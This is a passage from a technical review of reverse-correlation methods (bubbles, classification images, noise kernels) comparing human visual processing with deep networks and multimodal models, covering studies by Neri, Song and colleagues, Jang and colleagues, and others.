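Murray and Gold also argued that bubbles can change how people do a task. They asked three students to tell fat from thin Kanizsa squares through about 30 small bubbles. In one condition the notched disks faced inwards and formed a square, and in the other they all faced the same way. In earlier experiments with ordinary noise, people shown the second kind of stimulus had relied on a single disk. With bubbles, all three students used two or three, presumably because they had to use whichever disk was visible. The bubbles images were also blank in the gaps between the disks, because a hole that reveals a blank part of the image can't help anyone answer. Classification images had shown the influence of illusory contours in those gaps.

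Gosselin and Schyns objected that the linear observer is too simple a model for judging research on how people categorise images. They also argued that bubbles one pixel wide would avoid the blur, and that dividing the result by the signal difference would then recover the template wherever the two signals differ. They reported an experiment on faces in which bubbles and ordinary noise gave roughly similar results, as evidence that bubbles do not change people's strategies.

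Murray and Gold (2004), in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*, answered that people often use regions where the signals don't differ, such as the fixed line in a vernier task, and that division can't recover these regions. Where the signals differ only slightly, dividing by the difference magnifies the random error, by a factor of 100 if the difference is 0.01. They also criticised how Gosselin and Schyns calculated the classification image for faces, and pointed out that finding one task in which bubbles cause no change doesn't show that bubbles never cause one.

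Murray and Gold are right about linear observers, as their formula shows. Their evidence about strategies is narrower. It comes from three people doing one task, and the stimuli differed somewhat from those in the comparison experiment. It shows that bubbles can change an observer's strategy, but not how often they do. Murray and Gold acknowledged that nobody yet knew what a bubbles image measures for nonlinear observers.

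Their suggested improvement was to multiply each pixel's contrast by Gaussian noise with a mean of 1 and a small standard deviation, such as 0.1. The whole image then stays visible while parts of it become slightly stronger or weaker. Stein's lemma shows what this would measure in any system, including a deep network. If the experimenter multiplies pixel xᵢ by 1 + εᵢ, then

E[εᵢ f] = s² E[xᵢ × (slope of f at pixel i)]

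where f is the response, s is the standard deviation of ε, and the slope is taken at the noisy image. Researchers who study networks already use the product of gradient and pixel value to explain a network's output, under the name *gradient × input*. The product is zero wherever the image has no contrast, so this method has the same blind spot as bubbles.

In 2021, Thoret and colleagues treated additive noise and bubbles together as ways to probe machine classifiers. A trained network can't adopt a new strategy as a person can, because its weights are fixed. But its templates M(x) depend on the image, and an image that is mostly hidden may be far from anything in the training data. What fills the hidden area, such as grey, black or a blurred copy of the image, may therefore affect the result.

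### Multimodal models

Most of the networks in these experiments are convolutional classifiers designed between 2012 and 2019. Researchers can also run psychophysical experiments on multimodal language models, which accept images and text, because these models can answer questions about a picture in words. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) used prompts to measure how sensitive several open models were to patterns of different spatial frequencies, and checked how much the wording of the prompt affected the results. Such a measurement shows which frequencies a model can detect, but not which parts of an image make a given answer more or less likely, which a noise kernel could show. Researchers have already estimated temporal kernels for language models, as in *Counting on Thinking* (2026).

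Measuring a spatial kernel would be slower with a language model than with a small classifier. At one query per second, a million trials with full-size colour noise would take about 12 days, and 5,250 trials with coarse grey blocks would take an hour and a half. Language models usually generate words partly at random, which acts as internal noise. If the researcher can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no", this noise disappears and each trial gives a graded response. The prompt should stay the same across trials, since a model whose answers change with the wording may have a different kernel for each wording.

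## Humans and networks tested on the same noisy images

A person and a network can be equally accurate while using different filters. The person in the toy case from the first section has the template (0, −0.5, 1, −0.5, 0), internal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a d' of 0.63. A network with the template (0, 0.87, 1, 0.87, 0) and no internal noise has the same d', although it adds the brightness of the neighbouring pixels and the person subtracts it. Their classification images would look quite different. If both say "yes" to half of a set of pure-noise images, they agree on only 52% of the images. The person would repeat about 70% of their own answers if shown the same set again.

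For linear observers, equal accuracy can imply that the filters differ. A network without internal noise loses efficiency only because its template differs from the ideal one, so if it is no more efficient than a person with internal noise, its template must match the ideal less closely. In this example, the squared correlation with the ideal template is 0.4 for the network and 0.67 for the person.

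Kernels are a better basis for comparison, but only if the experiments match, because a kernel depends on the base image, the noise and any smoothing as well as on the observer. If researchers show people and networks the same kind of images and analyse the answers in the same way, these factors can't explain a difference between the kernels. They can still hide a difference, because heavy smoothing makes any two kernels look more alike.

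### Bar detection in people and in LeNet-5

Neri (2022), in *Deep networks may capture biological behavior for shallow, but not deep, empirical characterizations*, compared humans and networks on a simple task. A bright bar appears at one of two marked places in visual noise, and the observer reports which. Neri measured sensitivity, first-order kernels and second-order kernels (which come from the covariance of the noise) at several contrasts and signal-to-noise ratios. The signal-to-noise ratio is the brightness of the bar divided by the standard deviation of the noise, while contrast scales the bar and the noise together.

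Varying the contrast is a good test of a model. If the whole image fades, an unbiased linear observer without internal noise gives exactly the same answers, because all its weighted sums shrink by the same factor. People do not behave this way. In *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, eight people each completed more than 15,000 trials of a similar task. Two patches of 13 vertical bars flashed for 50 milliseconds on either side of a cross, and the central bar of one patch was brighter. The experiment combined four contrasts with four signal-to-noise ratios:

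| Human measure | Contrast cut to an eighth | Signal-to-noise ratio cut to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Falls by about a third | Falls to about a seventh |
| Internal noise | Rises by 40% | No clear change |
| First-order kernel | Gains negative flanks | Shape unchanged |
| Departure from a linear template | Increases | No clear change |

The kernels also had negative flanks at low contrast when the analysis included only the first trial of each 50-trial block, before people could know what contrast to expect. The change therefore doesn't depend on people adjusting their strategy during a block.

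In the 2022 comparison, LeNet-5, a small convolutional network originally designed to read digits, learned the task easily and closely matched human sensitivity across the whole grid of contrasts and signal-to-noise ratios. But its first-order kernels did not match the human ones, especially in how they changed across conditions, and its second-order kernels differed even more. Neri found similar discrepancies with other detection tasks and other popular networks. The discrepancies remained when the training was changed, even when the network had first learned a different task.

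Kernels are a stricter test partly because they contain more numbers. With 13 bars and 16 conditions, a model has to match only 16 sensitivities, but 208 first-order weights and 1,456 second-order entries. Any simplified model will get some of these wrong, but LeNet-5's kernels also followed a different pattern across conditions, which is more serious than small errors.

### Training a network to imitate the human process

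To test whether the mismatch arose because these networks can't compute what people compute, Neri built a circuit to stand in for the human observer, fed it random input, and trained networks to imitate it. The networks then learned the richer kernels too, so a lack of capacity did not cause the mismatch.

The usual training goal is a more likely cause. A network trained on the correct answers needs only to detect the bar, and the ideal template for detecting it has no weight outside the bar. Negative flanks don't improve the network's score, so training doesn't favor them.

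*The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* proposes a circuit that reproduces the main human results. Its two branches apply the same filter, which has a positive centre and a negative surround, at every position. One branch passes on the filter outputs unchanged, while the other squares them and divides the results by their total plus a constant. As contrast rises, this division limits the squared branch's output, so the other branch has relatively more influence and the observer becomes more linear.

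A network's success at imitating a circuit shows that suitable weights exist and that training on the circuit's outputs can find them. It doesn't show that a network would acquire the same weights by learning to recognise objects. In a later talk, *The unreasonable recalcitrance of human vision to theoretical domestication*, Neri (2023) presented the network comparison as an attempt to find out whether the peculiarities of human vision could be learned from constraints such as the statistics of the natural environment. The results so far suggest that standard training is not enough, but they leave open whether training on a different task or different images would be.

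### Unpublished kernels for bars in natural scenes

Neri's laboratory has also described an unpublished comparison in which the target bar appeared in photographs. Nine people completed about 130,000 trials. The laboratory computed two-dimensional kernels for four conditions, in which the bar was aligned or misaligned with the local structure of the scene and the noise was artificial or came from the scene.

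AlexNet's kernels looked entirely different from the human ones. VGG's showed similar vertical structure in all four conditions, as expected from an observer that applies a fixed template regardless of the scene. SqueezeNet's kernels appeared to resemble the human ones, even though SqueezeNet is much smaller than VGG and less accurate at classifying photographs. However, one network has to come closest in any comparison of several networks with people, so a visible resemblance is weak evidence until someone measures it and replicates it with new data.

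Deep networks have done better on a coarser measure. In Neri's 2017 experiments with striped patches in photographs, people's performance at a location depended on how much information it gave about the objects in the scene. Neri used computer-vision models to map this information, and only the deep networks produced maps that correlated measurably with the human results. A network can therefore help predict where people will do well even if its filter differs from theirs.

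### Male and female faces

Song, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, reported much closer agreement for one network. VGG-Face had learned to identify 2,662 people from more than two million photographs. Song and colleagues replaced its final layer with two units, one for male and one for female, and trained only the connections to those units on 21,458 photographs of 52 people. The network then classified 98.6% of photographs of new people correctly. AlexNet, which had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of objects, reached 89.3% after the same change and training.

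The base image was a face halfway between an average male and an average female face. The noise consisted of small striped patches at five scales, with 4,092 random amplitudes per image. Each network classified 20,000 noisy faces, and 16 students classified 1,000 each. The researchers then correlated each network's classification image with the pooled human one:

| Stripes (cycles per image) | Noise components | VGG-Face and people | AlexNet and people |
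|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.87 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 48 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 192 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 768 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 3,072 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| All | 4,092 | 0.73 | −0.04 |

These correlations come from the averaged noise without the base face, so the face did not inflate them. At the two coarsest scales, the averaged noise from VGG-Face clearly resembled that from people, but the averaged noise from AlexNet did not. At 8 cycles per image, the two networks were equally similar to people.

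Random error could have caused the low correlations at fine scales. Suppose each of the 3,072 finest components really differed between "male" and "female" trials by about 0.01 standard deviations, with exactly the same pattern in VGG-Face and in people. The sampling error is about 0.014 for the network and 0.016 for the people, so the measured correlation would still be only about 0.3. The data therefore support a shared coarse template but provide little evidence about whether the fine detail differs.

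Another comparison in the paper is less informative than it looks. The 1,885 components with the largest effects in VGG-Face accounted for 80% of the summed effects in the network and 48% in people. But those are 46% of all the components, so they would account for about 46% in people even if the human weights were unrelated to the network's. Sampling error alone would give about 76% for the network, because choosing the largest values also selects the largest errors.

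Song and colleagues attribute VGG-Face's human-like result to its training in telling individuals apart. Architecture can't explain the result, because VGG-16 has the same architecture but was trained to classify objects, and its kernel was largely different from the human one. The amount of exposure to faces might explain it, though. AlexNet and VGG-16 were trained on some faces, but VGG-Face was trained on millions and little else. Training a network on the same faces for a different task would separate the effect of the task from the effect of exposure.

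AlexNet's result also calls for caution because its classification image did not correctly separate real male and female faces. Song and colleagues used each classification image as a simple template for sorting 26,902 faces. The average male and female scores were 1.62 standard deviations apart with VGG-Face's image and 1.58 apart with the human image. With AlexNet's image, they were 0.35 apart in the wrong direction, about as large a difference as the 0.30 from a scrambled image. Yet AlexNet itself classified 89% of clear faces correctly, so the kernel estimated from its responses to noisy faces does not describe how it classified clear ones.

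AlexNet was also biased towards "male" when it classified noisy faces. The researchers corrected for this by calling a face male if it activated the "male" unit more than the average noisy face did. This change probably did little harm, since the two criteria produced almost identical images for VGG-Face, with a correlation of 0.99. But the bias suggests that the noise had pushed AlexNet away from the conditions in which it normally works.

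### Unusual sensitivity to white noise

Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, found that networks of that period coped with noise much less well than people. Twenty people and eight networks, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, sorted 800 photographs into 16 categories. Some photographs were mixed with white noise and others with spatially correlated noise whose spectrum resembled that of natural scenes. The researchers measured how clear the photograph had to be for 50% correct answers, on a scale from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise:

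| Observer | White noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Standard networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

The networks needed clearer images than people did in both kinds of noise. White noise was harder than correlated noise for the networks, but easier for people. This surprised Jang and colleagues, because a system can remove much of the white noise by averaging over neighbouring pixels. In strong white noise, the networks tended to classify images as "hare", "cat" or "couch".

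Training VGG-19 at only one noise level made it better with noisy images but worse with clear ones. Training it on a mixture of clear and noisy images avoided the problem. After training on clear images and both types of noise, VGG-19 outperformed all 20 people in both noise types and, like people, did better in white noise than in the other type.

Training on noise also made the network better at predicting which photographs people would find hard. In a second experiment, each photograph gradually emerged from white noise until the person recognised it. The correlation between human and network thresholds across photographs was 0.24 for a standard VGG-19 and 0.53 for the noise-trained one. The correlation between the thresholds of two halves of the human group was 0.94. Even the noise-trained network, which was more accurate than people, had difficulty with different images.

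These results complicate any comparison of kernels in the same noise. With white noise and a clarity of 0.4, a typical person in this experiment would answer more than half of the trials correctly, and a typical standard network fewer than half. Because they would be at different *operating points*, or levels of performance, a difference between their kernels might come from how badly the noise disrupted each observer rather than from how they recognise objects under normal conditions.

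### Why the bar and face results differ

Unfamiliarity with noise could plausibly explain AlexNet's strange face kernel, since the network learned the task from ordinary photographs. But VGG-Face also learned from ordinary photographs, and its results still agreed with people's. Unfamiliarity is a less convincing explanation for the bar results, because LeNet-5 learned that task well and matched human sensitivity throughout the grid.

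The type of noise may also have helped VGG-Face. Song and colleagues' noise had equal variance at each of five scales, each with twice the spatial frequency of the one before. Natural scenes have a similar balance of coarse and fine detail. Standard networks tolerate such noise better than white noise, and people use information in it more efficiently.

The task is another likely factor. The human face kernel, used as a single template, separated the scores for male and female faces by 1.58 standard deviations, enough to classify about 79% of them correctly if the scores are normally distributed. A coarse template is therefore useful for this task, which would favor its use by both people and a network trained on faces. In the bar task, people's kernels have features that the ideal template lacks, and training a network for accuracy does not favor those features. Networks may resemble people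 mainly where human processing is already well suited to the task.

The depth of the analysis explains only part of the difference. Song and colleagues measured one first-order kernel per observer, with one base face and one noise level, so their experiment could not have shown whether VGG-Face's kernel changed with contrast differently from people's, or whether its second-order kernel differed. But LeNet-5 failed to match people even in its first-order kernels, and so did AlexNet in the face task.

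Repeating the face experiment at several contrasts would help settle the matter. A full second-order kernel for 4,092 noise components would have more than eight million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from 16,000 human trials. But a kernel limited to the 60 components at the two coarsest scales, where VGG-Face and people agreed, would have only 1,830.

### Matching the noise or matching the performance

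Researchers can show people and networks the same noisy images, or adjust the noise separately for each until both are equally accurate. Using the same images lets researchers compare answers image by image, but one observer may be close to guessing while the other is almost always right. An observer who seldom makes errors provides little information per trial.

Rafiei (2024) matched performance instead, choosing a noise level for each network that brought its overall accuracy to the human level. The stimuli then differ, which is a disadvantage because different noise can produce different kernels even if the mechanism is the same. In the theory section, for instance, the kernel of the observer with two one-pixel filters changed when the noise became weaker, although the filters stayed the same.

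Depending on the task, matching a network's accuracy to people's may require making its images harder or clearer. Reith and Wandell (2019) found that a ResNet-18 performed as well as an ideal observer that knew the signal exactly, both with striped patterns and with several kinds of real-world images, including faces. An experimenter would have to make such a network's images harder to bring it down to human accuracy. The standard networks in Jang and colleagues' experiment would have needed clearer images than people did to reach the same accuracy.

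Matching performance works well when the researcher wants to measure the threshold itself. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise from one narrow range of spatial frequencies at a time and measured how much was needed to reduce accuracy to 50%. If weak noise in a range is enough, the observer depends heavily on that range. The researchers tested 14 people and 76 networks on the same 1,100 photographs, after reducing their contrast to 20% so that strong noise would not be clipped.

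People relied on a band of frequencies about one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency was about twice its lowest. The networks, which included convolutional networks and transformers, relied on a band two to four times wider. Training some of the networks to resist *adversarial attacks*, small changes to an image designed to cause errors, made them more robust but widened the band further. The method does not use the noise on individual trials, so it shows which frequencies matter but not the sign or position of any weight.

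Peiris, Patel and Murray (2026), in *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers*, tested whether networks' wider bands mean that they make better use of the available information. They compared 18 networks with five ideal observers. The networks' bands were about two octaves wide, as in the earlier study. The ideal observers relied most on the lowest frequencies and gradually less on higher ones, so the networks were not using the whole range of useful information. In white noise, the networks' efficiency was about 0.00007, meaning that they needed about 14,000 times as much signal energy as the ideal observer, or about 120 times the contrast.

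The researcher can also keep the images identical and add internal noise to the network, adjusting it until the network repeats its answers as often as the person does. In a linear observer, this noise lowers d' and shrinks the kernel without changing its shape. If the network's accuracy still differs from the person's, internal noise is no longer an obvious explanation, and the researcher can look for a difference in the template or in nonlinear processing.

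Testing a range of conditions, as Neri did, is safer still. If people and a network used the same mechanism at different operating points, the network's kernel at one contrast should resemble the human kernel at another. If the kernels don't match under any conditions, a simple difference in operating point is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

### Human answers as test data

Researchers can use *HELIOS* (Human Elementary Input Output Specification) for such comparisons. It is a collection of more than a million human responses from Neri's laboratory, in four parts of about 520,000, 200,000, 100,000 and 250,000 trials. Each trial includes the noisy image and the person's answer, for example whether a target bar was present. The files also contain details such as the contrast and an identifier for the person.

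The collection is well suited to measuring kernels. A researcher can run a new network on the same images, calculate its kernels in the same way, and compare them with the human ones without testing more people. The collection can't show whether a network recognises objects as people do, because the images are noisy versions of a few simple patterns and the answers are simple judgements.

Researchers can also train a network to reproduce the human answers, including the errors. This favors learning negative flanks in a way that training for accuracy doesn't. Accurate predictions alone would not prove that the network uses the human mechanism. A stricter test would be to exclude all trials at one contrast from training and check whether the network's kernels at that contrast match the human ones.

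In *Scene Structure Predicts Perceptual Decisions in Naturalistic Detection Tasks*, Yang, Vercillo and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict whether people would respond correctly when looking for a small target in a natural scene. The networks made reliable predictions from the background alone, and predicted better when people were less certain of the target's position. This shows that the scene systematically affects how well people do, but it doesn't identify the filters they apply to the target.

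### Tests of newer models

*A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* (2026) proposes testing vision models on basic facts about human perception, an idea that dates from a 2022 talk. The ten properties it lists include sensitivity to colour and to stripes of different widths, the levelling-off of responses at high contrast, the effects of surrounding patterns, and receptive fields. Researchers can measure receptive fields with noise or single points of light, but according to the article, reverse correlation is not yet widely used in machine learning. In a trial of three models, the one whose parameters came from experiments on people behaved most like humans.

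Most vision networks have no output that indicates whether a faint pattern is present, so the researcher has to add a read-out that turns their internal activity into a decision. The article also explains that a sufficiently clever read-out can make a poor model look human, while a crude one can make a good model look unlike a human. Song and colleagues had a similar problem, because their kernels describe each network's fixed features together with the new final layer they trained.

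Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human ...*, ran nine tests on 45 image encoders, including versions of DINOv2, OpenCLIP and SAM-2. They measured how different two images were to a model by the angle between its internal responses to them. The models agreed best with people on contrast masking, in which a background pattern makes a target harder to see, and less well on detecting faint patterns. DINOv2 came closest to people overall. Cai and colleagues chose the angle because it fitted the human data better than other measures they tried, which may make the models look slightly more human than a measure chosen independently of that data would have.

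Multimodal language models avoid this problem because they can answer in words. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* asked eight open models with about two to eight billion parameters whether they could see a pattern in filtered noise. Their sensitivity curves correlated with the human curve at 0.31 to 0.86, but no model matched both its shape and its overall level. Most were less sensitive than people to coarse patterns. The results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026, which are much larger.

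None of these tests measured a noise kernel, and no published study seems to compare people's kernels with those of a current multimodal model. HELIOS already has the human data for such a comparison, so a researcher would only need to collect the model's answers.
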